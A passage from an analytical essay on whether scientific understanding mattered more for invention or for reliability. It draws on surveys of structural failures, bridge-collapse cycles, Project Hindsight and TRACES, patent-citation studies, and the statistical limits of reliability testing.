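| Telescope, 1608 | Little of use | Kepler's design with two convex lenses, 1611 | No important role |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Air pressure, but not heat engines | Thermodynamics, from about 1850 | Boiler experiments, 1831–36 |
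| Airplane, 1903 | Measured data and a propeller theory, but no theory of lift | Wing theory, after 1903 | Stability and flutter theory |
| Radio, 1890s | Maxwell's equations, 1865 | Information theory, 1948 | Error-correcting codes |
| Turbojet, 1937 on a test bench | Aerodynamics and thermodynamics | Better compressor and turbine blades | Study of blade vibration and fatigue |
| Reactor, 1942 | Fission physics | Design of fuel and core | Delayed neutrons, known before start-up |
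| Electronic computer, 1940s | Turing's universal machine, 1936 | Theory of algorithms | Error-correcting codes and proofs about programs |
| Transistor, 1947 | Quantum theory of solids | Junction transistor | Study of unstable surfaces |

Two of LeCun's five examples need little correction. Spectacle makers had the telescope before anyone could explain how it worked, and the steam engine came before thermodynamics. The airplane came before aerodynamics only if aerodynamics means the theory of lift and excludes the Wrights' tables. Radio came before information theory, which explains how much data a channel can carry, but after Maxwell's theory, which explains why radio waves exist. The computer came before computer science was a university subject, but Alan Turing had described a machine that could run any program before anyone built an electronic one. Historians dispute how much he influenced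 the builders.

The table is stronger evidence against the function claim than against the timing claim. Theory improved performance in all eight cases, including those where it came late. It also helped prevent failures in most of them, so the two uses usually go together. But the table cannot show which use mattered more, and the cases are too few and too famous to represent technology in general.

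### What trial and error can reach

The machines that came before their theory were worth having even in poor versions. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1 per cent of its coal's energy into work, but coal mines could still use it because they had coal to spare. A poor telescope still magnifies, and a poor glider still flies a short way. Makers could then improve these early versions, using measurement or craft to tell whether a change had helped.

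A reactor is different because nothing useful happens until *k* reaches 1. A pile below that threshold still multiplies neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1 − *k*), which is tenfold at 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99. Fermi could use this to tell how close he was, but only because he knew what to measure and why it mattered. The gas turbine had a similar threshold, where it could drive its own compressor. Radio and the transistor fall in between, since Hughes and Losev each found a working effect by accident but could not take it much further.

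A technology that can be developed by trial and error can also spread before anyone understands its dangers. Nobody had to know why boilers burst to build and sell them, so thousands were in use before the Franklin Institute began its experiments. Fermi's team had to understand the reaction before they could start it, so they also knew how it could run away. Still, theory did not predict every problem. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut itself down within about a day of reaching power because a form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing the neutrons. The physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers had built 2,004 in case something unexpected happened. Loading the spare channels with uranium got the reactor running again.

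## What surveys of failures say about missing knowledge

Hanford's builders could not have read about their xenon problem anywhere, but the designers of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge could have found warnings in print. To prevent failures like Hanford's, engineers need new research, while for failures like Tacoma's they need to make better use of what is already known. Engineers cannot tell from single accidents which kind is more common, so several have sorted hundreds of failures by cause.

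### The Swiss study of 800 failures

Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, examined 800 cases of damage to buildings and other structures. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse (2014) report in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* that insurance companies supplied the cases. Most were little known. About half cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs, and well over half came to light during construction.

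The Swiss study asked how the people responsible had dealt with whatever started the damage, such as an unexpected load. Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007), in *Design of Safe Timber Structures*, reprint the answers for 723 cases:

| How they had dealt with the influence that started the damage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Did not consider it | 26% |
| Considered it incorrectly | 26% |
| Considered it insufficiently | 16% |
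| Considered it and accepted the risk | 22% |
| Investigators could not tell | 10% |

The first three rows add up to 68 per cent, or about three-quarters of the cases in which the investigators could tell. But the rows describe what the builders did, and none separates a load that nobody had discovered from one that the engineer forgot. Nobody can consider a wholly unknown influence, so failures caused by one must be in the first row or the last. Those two rows total 36 per cent, which is a rough ceiling, and the true share is probably much lower. Hauser (1979), in *Lessons From European Failures*, reviewed an investigation of about 800 failures, presumably the same one, and concluded that very few of the errors were unavoidable and that in most cases a little more checking would have helped considerably.

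Another survey, by Walker, attributes 7 per cent of failures to "unforeseeable" causes. Frühwald and colleagues show that these causes are misuse, sabotage, natural catastrophe and deterioration, so the figure isn't the share of failures caused by gaps in engineering science. Walker's largest group, at 36 per cent, came from a poor appreciation of the loads or of how the structure would really behave. This group would include failures caused by a newly discovered phenomenon, along with many in which the designer overlooked a known one.

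### Absence, ignorance and rejection

George Sowers, an American specialist in soils and foundations, asked the question more directly. Sowers (1993), in *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures*, evaluated about 500 failures, most of them from his own unpublished investigations, and assigned them to three causes:

- Absence: the technology that would have prevented the failure did not exist yet (12 per cent, or about 60 cases).
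- Ignorance: it existed, but the people responsible did not know about it (33 per cent, about 165 cases).
- Rejection: they could have used it and did not (55 per cent, about 275 cases).

STRUCTURE's *Unrecognized Knowledge*, by the forensic engineer Julie Mark Cohen, reports a failure that fits the description of ignorance. High-strength steel rods broke soon after builders installed them in a marine structure in the early 2000s. The process of coating them with zinc had made the steel brittle. An American standard on zinc coating had warned about this since 1974, but the rods had their own standard.

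The collapse of five balconies in Maastricht in 2003, which killed two people, looks more like rejection. During construction, people on the site noticed cracks in the lowest slab, near the narrow concrete ridge that carried a column, and fitted a steel support. Terwel and colleagues report that a criminal court fined the engineer €22,500 because nobody had adequately checked the design of the ridge or investigated further once the cracks appeared.

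If Sowers sorted his cases correctly, knowing about every undiscovered phenomenon in advance would have prevented about one failure in eight. If his 500 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. But they came from a consultant's files, and a bigger worry is that he alone decided what counted as available knowledge. Even if a third of his ignorance cases really involved something that nobody understood at the time, the share for absence would be 23 per cent rather than 12.

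### Why "human error" does not settle the question

Other surveys seem to agree with Sowers. Terwel (2014), in *Structural safety*, attributes 80 to 85 per cent of structural failures to shortcomings in design and construction. A committee of the US National Academies judged that human error may account for as many as 90 per cent. *Causes of Structural Failures with Steel Structures* (2017) draws on more than 400 collapses and other incidents over four centuries and most often finds a gross human error.

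These figures are weaker evidence about missing science than they appear, because the surveys contrast human error with bad luck, such as a freak storm or a weak beam that happens to meet a heavy load. If an engineer correctly applies the best theory of his day to something it does not cover, the resulting failure is not bad luck in this sense, so it is likely to count as human error. Kaminetzky, as Frühwald and colleagues report, concluded that every failure is a human error and comes from ignorance, carelessness or greed. That scheme has no category for failures caused by phenomena unknown to science, so anyone who uses it will find none. The estimate that few failures come from undiscovered phenomena therefore rests mostly on Sowers, with some support from Hauser.

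More recent data do little to fill the gap. Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections with 741 cases in all:

| Source | Cases | Main cause arose in design | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in *Cobouw*, a building-industry newspaper | 401 | 15% | 43 |
| Confidential reports of mistakes | 189 | 61% | 0 |
| Arbitration awards in building disputes | 151 | 26% | 1 |

The share of failures that began in design varies fourfold between the three collections, although they cover the same country and roughly the same years. Over 80 per cent of the confidential reports came from building inspectors and structural engineers, who often caught mistakes before they did damage. Newspapers rarely report a wrong drawing that somebody corrected. All three collections classify errors under headings such as design, construction and use, so a failure caused by a previously unknown phenomenon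 would again be counted as an ordinary mistake. The collections also cover only a small part of the estimated 20,000 building mistakes the Dutch industry makes each year.

### Insurance files, hindsight and weight

If the source of the cases can change the share of design errors fourfold, it can also affect how often investigators find that the necessary knowledge existed. Insurers and arbitrators want to know who should pay. "Nobody could have known" is a defence, so the other side's experts have a reason to look for a rule that the designer broke. Frühwald and colleagues point out that the people involved also have a strong interest in hiding facts. According to Ren, safety researchers distinguish between blaming errors on traits such as carelessness (the "person approach") and examining the conditions people work in (the "system approach"). Legal disputes favour the person approach, and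 probably inflate the share of failures that investigators attribute to unused knowledge.

Hindsight has the same effect, because an investigator who knows what broke also knows which old paper to look for. Failures can also be hard to classify. In the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, welded joints fractured in many steel-framed buildings. Cohen counts this as a failure to use existing knowledge, because designers had concentrated the resistance to earthquakes in a few very large joints instead of spreading it evenly. But she also says that textbooks didn't mention that nobody had built and tested joints with members that large, so another surveyor could reasonably attribute the fractures to knowledge that didn't yet exist.

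The surveys also give a cracked cellar wall the same weight as the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, which killed 75 people. If undiscovered phenomena mostly affect large and ambitious structures, they will account for a larger share of deaths than of failures. For example, if Sowers's absence cases had killed five times as many people on average as his other cases, 12 per cent of the failures would have caused about 41 per cent of the deaths. But weighting failures by deaths would give no weight to the Tacoma collapse, which killed nobody yet changed how engineers design every long bridge.

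### Five bridge failures, thirty years apart

In 1977 Paul Sibly, who had just written a doctoral thesis on predicting structural failures, and his adviser, A. C. Walker, published a study of the large failures that surveys count only once. They examined 143 accidents, according to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, and picked out a series in which a well-established type of bridge had suddenly failed:

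| Year | Bridge | Type | What the designers had not allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Sideways buckling and twisting of the girders |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | The full force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of members under compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Oscillation in the wind |
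| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates that were slightly out of shape and under stress from welding |

Sibly and Walker argued that the designers had followed the accepted method of their day. The method left out some effect that had been too weak to matter in the early, smaller bridges of each type. The effect grew as spans grew, until it brought a bridge down. By then engineers had forgotten why the method worked and what its limits were, and somebody "simply extended the design method once too often".

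A straight strut under compression shows how this can happen. It can fail by crushing or by bowing sideways, and the load at which it bows is

*P* = π²*EI*/*L*²

where *L* is its length and *EI* its stiffness in bending. Suppose that a strut crushes at 100 tonnes and would bow only at 400. A designer who checks for crushing alone will be right every time. If he makes the strut twice as long, it still crushes at 100 tonnes but now also bows at 100. At three times the length it bows at 44, and his calculation gives the same reassuring answer as before.

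This mechanism can operate even when the relevant science is known. Leonhard Euler, for example, derived the formula for struts in the eighteenth century. Brady reports warnings before each of the five failures. Before 1940, for instance, wind had set off potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge. Success could also make people less careful. According to a historian quoted by the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its design, but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well. The five failures therefore don't fit neatly under either heading. Engineers had once known that each method had limits, or could have worked them out, but the designers were no longer aware of them by the time it mattered.

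The failures were 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that this might be the time it takes one generation of engineers to lose touch with the one before. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that no gap would be shorter than 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. That would be impressive if Sibly and Walker had fixed the list before looking at the dates. But they chose a handful of accidents out of 143, using their own judgement about which ones showed a design type stretched too far. Adding the Niagara-Clifton suspension bridge, which fell in 1889, would split the 28-year gap into gaps of 10 and 18 years. Five events chosen in this way can suggest a cycle but cannot establish one, and Sibly and Walker themselves offered the timing only as "a point for discussion".

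### Petroski's forecast

In the early 1990s Petroski used the pattern to predict another major failure around 2000. He thought it would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. Spans were growing quickly, and on several bridges the cables shook alarmingly in wind and rain. Engineers fitted dampers, and Petroski acknowledged in 2004 that no completed bridge of this type had collapsed dramatically.

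He found a replacement in footbridges. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed so much on its opening day in 1999 that the authorities closed it, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. People walking push sideways to the left with one step and to the right with the next, so the push repeats at half the frequency of their footsteps. Both bridges had a natural sideways frequency close to this. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more. Footbridge designers had not allowed for this sideways force, although crowds had already made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987.

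The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation well, but they are weak support for the forecast. Petroski had named a different type of bridge and expected a dramatic failure, whereas London's bridge reopened in 2002 after engineers had modified it. He also leaves out the motorway bridge that collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007 because, as Brady explains, the cause was steel connecting plates that were too small rather than a new kind of behaviour. That exclusion follows from his definition, but if one can count a wobble and exclude a collapse after the event, almost any decade will seem to confirm the forecast. The next test is due around 2030, and it would be stronger evidence if somebody wrote down beforehand which failures will count.

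### Mature fields and new ones

The evidence suggests that in mature fields such as building and foundation engineering, failures rarely happen for lack of scientific knowledge. The share that only new science could have prevented is probably between 12 per cent, which is Sowers's figure, and a quarter.

Research may still be a good way to improve safety even there, because a discovery only has to be made once, while each generation of engineers needs training and each new building needs checking. Understanding may also reduce the other kinds of failure, since an engineer who knows why a rule exists has less reason to reject it and can tell when it no longer applies to a design.

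The share is also low partly because the technologies are old. The first time a structure fails in a new way, the cause may be unknown, but every later failure of the same kind counts as a failure to use existing knowledge. Suppose a technology can fail in ten ways, and each happens once before engineers know about it and five more times through carelessness. Unknown causes then account for 10 of the 60 failures over the technology's whole history, or 17 per cent, but for nearly all of the earliest ones. The share falls over time even if engineers are equally careful throughout.

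So unknown causes should be more common when a technology is new. We can't test this argument with the surveys, because they pool hundreds of failures from long-established trades without sorting them by how new each design was. Among individual cases, early steamboat boilers fit the argument fairly well, but the Comet fits it less well because fatigue was already an old problem.

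## What studies of invention say about its debt to science

While some researchers sort failures by cause, others trace the ideas behind successful inventions to see how many came from science. If understanding did little to make technologies possible, few of those ideas should have come from science.

### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know what it had gained. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) found that almost none of the ideas in the new weapons had come from people who were simply trying to extend knowledge, which alarmed many academic scientists.

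Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two naval mines, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for what was new in each compared with the equipment it replaced. Then they asked the engineers who had used each new idea where they had found it, and questioned each source in turn until they reached the originator. They called each contribution an event, a short piece of work from having an idea to first showing that it was feasible.

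The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Even the scientists usually had a practical problem in mind. At most three of the 710 events came from people mainly interested in knowledge for its own sake. Recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something in only two cases: the transistor and its solid-state relatives, and the thermal battery, which stays inert until heat melts the salts inside it. More often, scientists had explained a process or phenomenon that engineers were already using.

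These figures are weaker evidence about the role of understanding than they seem, because of how the teams drew their categories. The teams counted theoretical analysis and measurements of how materials and equipment behave as "technology" whenever a designer needed the results. The Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tables and the Stanford propeller tests would both have gone under that heading, though both count as understanding. So the 9 per cent covers only a certain kind of research, and understanding in the broader sense must have contributed to a good deal of the other 91 per cent.

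The teams also generally traced technology back only to 1945, though they accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935. They did not count anything that the old and new weapons had in common. Maxwell's equations, for example, got no credit for a 1960s radar because the radar it replaced had also depended on them. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technological events depended on science done after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from experiment, or needed no scientific explanation. Even with the scientific events added to the technological ones that depended on recent science, the total is under 24 per cent.

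The department didn't claim to have measured the value of basic science. It wrote in its report that people looking for a smaller, tougher amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor if they had known nothing about wave mechanics or electrons in solids. It also suggested that science contributed to weapons largely through education. About 92 per cent of the contributors whose backgrounds the teams knew had degrees in science or engineering, and they used laws such as Newton's and Boyle's without consulting any research. Engineers mostly wanted science to give them a formula, a graph or a table in a handbook.

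The teams counted each event equally, so the transistor counted for as much as a better way to weld aluminium. They justified this by arguing that a transistor would do little for a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still huge and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. Improving a simple howitzer took five to seven events, while going from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50. In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson, the project's two leaders, likewise attributed better weapons largely to many innovations working together.

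Dividing the credit for a weapon among its innovations makes little sense if the weapon needs all of them. A missile with 50 necessary parts fails if any one is removed, so each part is responsible for all of the performance, rather than 2 per cent of it. It is more useful to ask how hard each contribution would have been to replace, which we can't learn by counting events. Engineers could probably have found another way to save weight on a howitzer more easily than another route to the transistor.

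### TRACES and the longer view

The year before the final Hindsight report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES). Volume 1* (1968) gave nearly the opposite answer. The study was sponsored by the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research in American universities. The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES). Volume 2* contains the working papers. The researchers chose five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (trapping unstable molecules in frozen gas so that chemists can study them).

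One study classified the key events behind each innovation it examined. About 70 per cent were research with no practical mission, 20 per cent were research with one, and 10 per cent were development. Research without a mission was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 weapons and pieces of equipment | 5 civilian innovations |
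| Earliest events | Generally 1945, or 1935 for science | 1850s |
| What the researchers traced | Improvements on earlier equipment | The whole innovation |
| Share from research with no practical aim | Under 0.5% | About 70% |

The time window is the obvious explanation for the difference. In Hindsight's own data, research aimed at a particular problem seems to have taken about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research 20 years or more. A study covering 1945 to the early 1960s will miss much of the slower research.

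The dates in TRACES give a rough idea of how much this matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 per cent of the research without a mission was complete, but only 38 per cent of the research with one. Of 100 events split 70, 20 and 10 as above, someone who looked back only 20 years would find 21 from research without a mission, about 12 from research with one, and all 10 from development, assuming all the development happened in that period. The share from research without a mission would fall from 70 per cent to just under half. Looking back only ten years would reduce it to about 37 per cent.

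That is a large change, but the result is still far from Hindsight's fraction of 1 per cent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases and the definitions. The electron microscope and matrix isolation are research tools, so it is unsurprising that scientists helped develop them. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with an older one that did roughly the same job, so its teams were studying improvements rather than new inventions. Their report concedes that the first atomic bomb would have given a different result, because it seemed to come from a few major contributions by physicists such as Einstein and Fermi.

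The word "undirected" was also a problem. Hindsight's figure for undirected, or curiosity-driven, work relied on what researchers remembered about their motives when a Department of Defense team asked them, in some cases many years later. Some may have made their past work sound more purposeful than it was. A person's motive is also a poor guide to the kind of knowledge they produced. A physicist who studies electrons in crystals to improve a radio may learn the same thing as one who is merely curious.

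Each sponsor also found that its own kind of spending had paid off. The Department of Defense had directly funded 85 per cent of the events that its teams identified. Each study naturally started from the innovations its designers knew best, so I would not read either result as dishonest. But neither study can give a general figure for how much technology owes to science.

### Chains of citations

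Later researchers studied patents in bulk instead of choosing a handful of cases. A patent lists earlier patents and publications that bear on the invention. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used these lists to trace citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They measured the shortest chain of citations from each patent to an article. A patent that cites an article has a distance of 1, a patent that cites such a patent has a distance of 2, and so on.

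"The Dual Frontier", a 2017 paper, reported that 61 per cent of patents linked back through citations to at least one research article, and that 80 per cent of cited articles linked forward to a patent. One of the two researchers told Kellogg Insight, their business school's magazine, that this was "a much more widespread interaction between inventions and science" than expected. Most of the connections were indirect, typically two to four steps long. Molecular biology patents were close to science, while those for simple mechanical goods were much further from it or had no link to it. Computer science and materials science were close to patents, and mathematics was far from them.

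The 61 per cent needs careful reading, because long chains are easy to form. Suppose that only one patent in ten cites a scientific article, and that a new patent cites ten earlier patents chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them cites an article is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So even where direct use of science is rare, about two-thirds of patents could be within two citation steps of it. Real inventors don't choose citations at random, and a link through a closely related patent may reflect a substantial debt to science. But a chain of citations alone is weak evidence that an invention needed the science at the other end.

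Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more novel, judging by their text, and more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. They conclude that science helps firms profit from relatively new kinds of invention. This is evidence against the idea that science mainly makes existing technologies reliable, although firms that take big risks may simply be more likely to read scientific papers.

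Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tried to get closer to cause and effect in *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025). They used old funding scores to work out which grants the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would not have made with a much smaller budget, then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved since 2000. Only a few per cent of the drugs had patents that came directly from the grants, but more than half had patents that cited research the grants had supported. This is the same contrast as between Hindsight and TRACES, but within a single set of drugs. The drugs in the larger group might still have been invented without the grants, since another laboratory might have made the same discovery or the inventors might have managed without it.

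### Knowing where not to search

In *Science as a map in technological search* (2004), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson proposed an explanation of how science helps inventors, which counting links between inventions and science doesn't provide. They treated invention as a search through combinations of parts, and argued that science helps most when the parts interact strongly, because inventors can use it to identify combinations to avoid.

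A device that requires ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to harden a part or add a second valve, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible designs.

If each decision helps or hurts regardless of the other nine, the inventor can find the best of the 1,024 designs in eleven trials. The inventor builds one version, then tries each change in turn and keeps those that help, without needing to know why any of them works.

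Now suppose every decision affects all the others so strongly that a single change makes performance jump unpredictably. An inventor who makes one change at a time gets stuck on any design that beats the ten designs one change away. Because the designs' scores are unrelated, each design has a 1 in 11 chance of beating those ten, so we should expect the inventor could get stuck on about 93 of the 1,024 designs. Only one of those 93 is the best design overall. Trying designs in random order would take about 513 trials on average to reach it, even if the inventor recognised it at once.

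Suppose a theory settles three of the ten decisions in advance. When the parts interact, that leaves 2⁷, or 128, designs to search and cuts the average number of trials from about 513 to 65. In the easy case, where the parts don't interact, the same theory saves only three trials out of 11.

Fleming and Sorenson tested whether drawing on science makes inventions more useful, using about 17,000 American patents granted in May and June 1990. They used the patent office's categories to estimate how strongly each invention's parts interact. They took a category to be easy to combine if earlier inventors had combined it with many others, and to interact strongly, and so be hard to combine, if it had appeared in many patents but with few others. They used the number of times later patents cited an invention as a sign of its usefulness. Citing scientific literature was associated with greater usefulness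 mainly when the parts were hard to combine, and made little difference otherwise.

Both measures are indirect. A category may have few partners because nobody has tried many, and a much-cited patent may be important without being a good product. But the explanation suggests why trial and error worked for the steam engine and would not have worked for the nuclear reactor.

Fleming and Sorenson also thought that science encourages inventors to persist after failures, when trial and error alone would lead them to stop. But if a mistaken theory rules out the wrong three decisions, the best design is no longer among the 128 that the inventor will try. Hindsight provides some evidence of this danger. Several of the important scientific contributions that it identified came from people who disagreed with their colleagues about whether an approach was worth pursuing, left the group, found new funding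 and turned out to be right. The Department of Defense concluded that every field should have more than one source of funding.

### What a citation leaves out

Patent citations help an examiner decide whether an invention is new, and applicants, lawyers and examiners can all add them. A cited paper may have inspired the inventor, or a lawyer may have found it afterwards. Counting papers found afterwards makes the invention's debt to science look larger than it was.

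Other errors in citation counts make invention's debt to science look smaller. In *Lens or Prism?* (2013), Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen compared citations with a survey of industrial research managers and concluded that citations miss much of what firms learn from public research, especially through private contacts. Inventors also don't cite Newton's laws in a patent, or the course in which they learned to calculate a stress. If the Hindsight teams were right that science reaches weapons mainly through degrees and handbooks, citation counts are least likely to include the science that is most widely used.

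Citation counts also miss craft knowledge, such as a mechanic's feel for when a joint is tight enough, because it has no author or date to cite. An invention that combines one published theory with 20 unwritten workshop rules will look wholly scientific to somebody who counts citations. Leaving out craft and leaving out textbook science bias the count in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which matters more. That probably differs by field, with craft mattering more in machinery than in drugs.

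### The missing count for reliability

The patent evidence makes it hard to maintain that understanding did little for invention. It doesn't settle whether understanding did more for reliability, because these studies measure only the contribution to invention. To find out, someone would have to trace improvements in reliability back to science by the same method and compare the results.

A researcher could begin with patents, since patent offices already have categories for safety devices. The researcher could compare the distance to science of pressure-relief valves and other valves from the same years. If safety patents were consistently closer to science, that would support the function claim. The comparison would have to stay within each industry because, for reasons unrelated to safety, a safety device for a reactor will be closer to physics than a new kind of chair.

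Many of the best safety measures, such as a thicker boiler plate or a shorter interval between inspections, are never patented. Engineers write them into codes, manuals and design rules, so a fair comparison would have to trace the sources of those documents as well as those of patents. It would also need a different measure of success for safety rules. Later citations give some idea of an invention's influence, but a safety rule succeeds by preventing accidents, so researchers would need failure rates from before and after its adoption.

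Hindsight's records could provide an easier first attempt. The teams counted everything that made a weapon more cost-effective, without separating greater power from greater dependability. The improvements included a missile that could sit on a shelf for five years without maintenance and mines that were much more reliable than their predecessors. The final report summarizes all 710 events, so someone could mark whether each one made a weapon do more or fail less. Many would need both marks; for example, the howitzer's better steel made the gun lighter and let the barrel withstand the higher pressure needed to fire a shell further.

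## Testing, understanding and safety margins

Until somebody makes that comparison, we can ask how far an engineer could get in invention, and in reliability, by testing without any understanding. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew for twelve seconds, which was enough to prove that a powered machine could carry a person into the air. The flight gave almost no evidence of how often such a machine would kill its pilot, and another hundred flights of the same length would have added only a little.

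An inventor needs only one example to prove that a device can do something. Someone who says the device is safe is making a claim about all its future uses, but can support it only with the few uses that have already happened.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below some limit has to make the test long enough that a device exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

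e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the required test time *t* is about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years on one unit. Testing 1,000 units at once cuts this to 342 years, if none fails. Many short tests can replace one long test only if the risk of failure does not grow with age. For example, flying a thousand new aircraft for a year would not show how metal fatigue will affect them in their thirtieth year.

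The billion-hour figure comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite one catastrophic failure per billion hours as the usual limit for airliners and do not think it unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many systems that could cause one.

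*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, starts from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait on average more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also poor evidence of a rate. To tell such a system from one ten times worse, with only a small chance of error either way, testers would need to see about three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

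Testers normally repair faults as they find them, and the improvement so far can be used to estimate how much longer a program needs testing. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs and found that even the best would need 45,000 years. In another, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones get harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

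In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have since let engineers simulate far more hours of operation. The doubt is then whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that checks the system's outputs.

### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini analysed test results by the Bayesian method, in which an engineer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If the engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the device then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

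*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

On test evidence alone, a device that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. An engineer who already had good reasons to trust the device can be more confident. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer finishes a 1,000-hour test believing that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that belief, he had to give it a 46 per cent chance beforehand, so nearly all his confidence came from something other than the test.

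In the older branches of engineering, engineers rely largely on theory to judge what a test result covers. A beam that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50, so a single hard test covers a range of easier conditions. Engineers can also speed up a test by raising the stress. If crack growth rises with the fourth power of stress, raising the stress by 50% makes cracks grow about five times as fast (1.5⁴ ≈ 5), so a year of testing represents about five years of service. Engineers need the theory to know how much ordinary service a harder test represents, and even whether it is harder. When de Havilland overloaded its Comet test section, the overloads made the section last longer.

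Software offers much less of this. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next, and there is usually no equivalent of stress that testers can turn up. Other kinds of evidence do exist, but each has a weakness:

- Track record. If a firm's methods have produced *n* good systems out of *n*, and the engineer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes still leave an 8 per cent chance of a bad system. Nobody has a measure of how similar two programs are, either, so the record may not apply.
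- Redundancy. Voting between separately written programs helps much less if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that joint failures could be a thousand times as common as they would be by chance and still not appear in a century of testing. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would allow.
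- Proof. Mathematicians can prove that a program matches its specification. But they can make mistakes, and the specification may describe the real world wrongly.
- Small steps. A maker can improve the weakest part and leave the rest alone. This works if the parts interact simply, but in some large programs the repairs eventually did as much harm as good.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would justify only slightly stronger claims. One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to provide separate protection as well. By the formula above, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure, and running that many is feasible.

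Requirements have since become harder to meet. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor some twenty years earlier. They also complained that people credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on how reliable anyone could show software to be. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and how much people already know about similar systems.

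### Downer's objection

John Downer, a social scientist at the University of Bristol who studies technology, agrees that tests cannot demonstrate extreme reliability, but he doubts that theory can either. He describes a "march of nines" in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build a system that works 99.99 per cent of the time, engineers have to foresee whatever might go wrong once in 10,000 hours, and for 99.999 per cent, once in 100,000 hours. Every model leaves out some of the real world, and each added nine makes it more likely that something left out will matter. He estimates that airliners' critical systems now fail less than once in a billion hours, and he thinks no model could be accurate enough to predict such a low rate.

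His point is easy to put into numbers. Let *p* be the failure rate that a model predicts, *q* the chance that the model is seriously wrong, and *r* the failure rate if it is. The rate an engineer should expect is

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*

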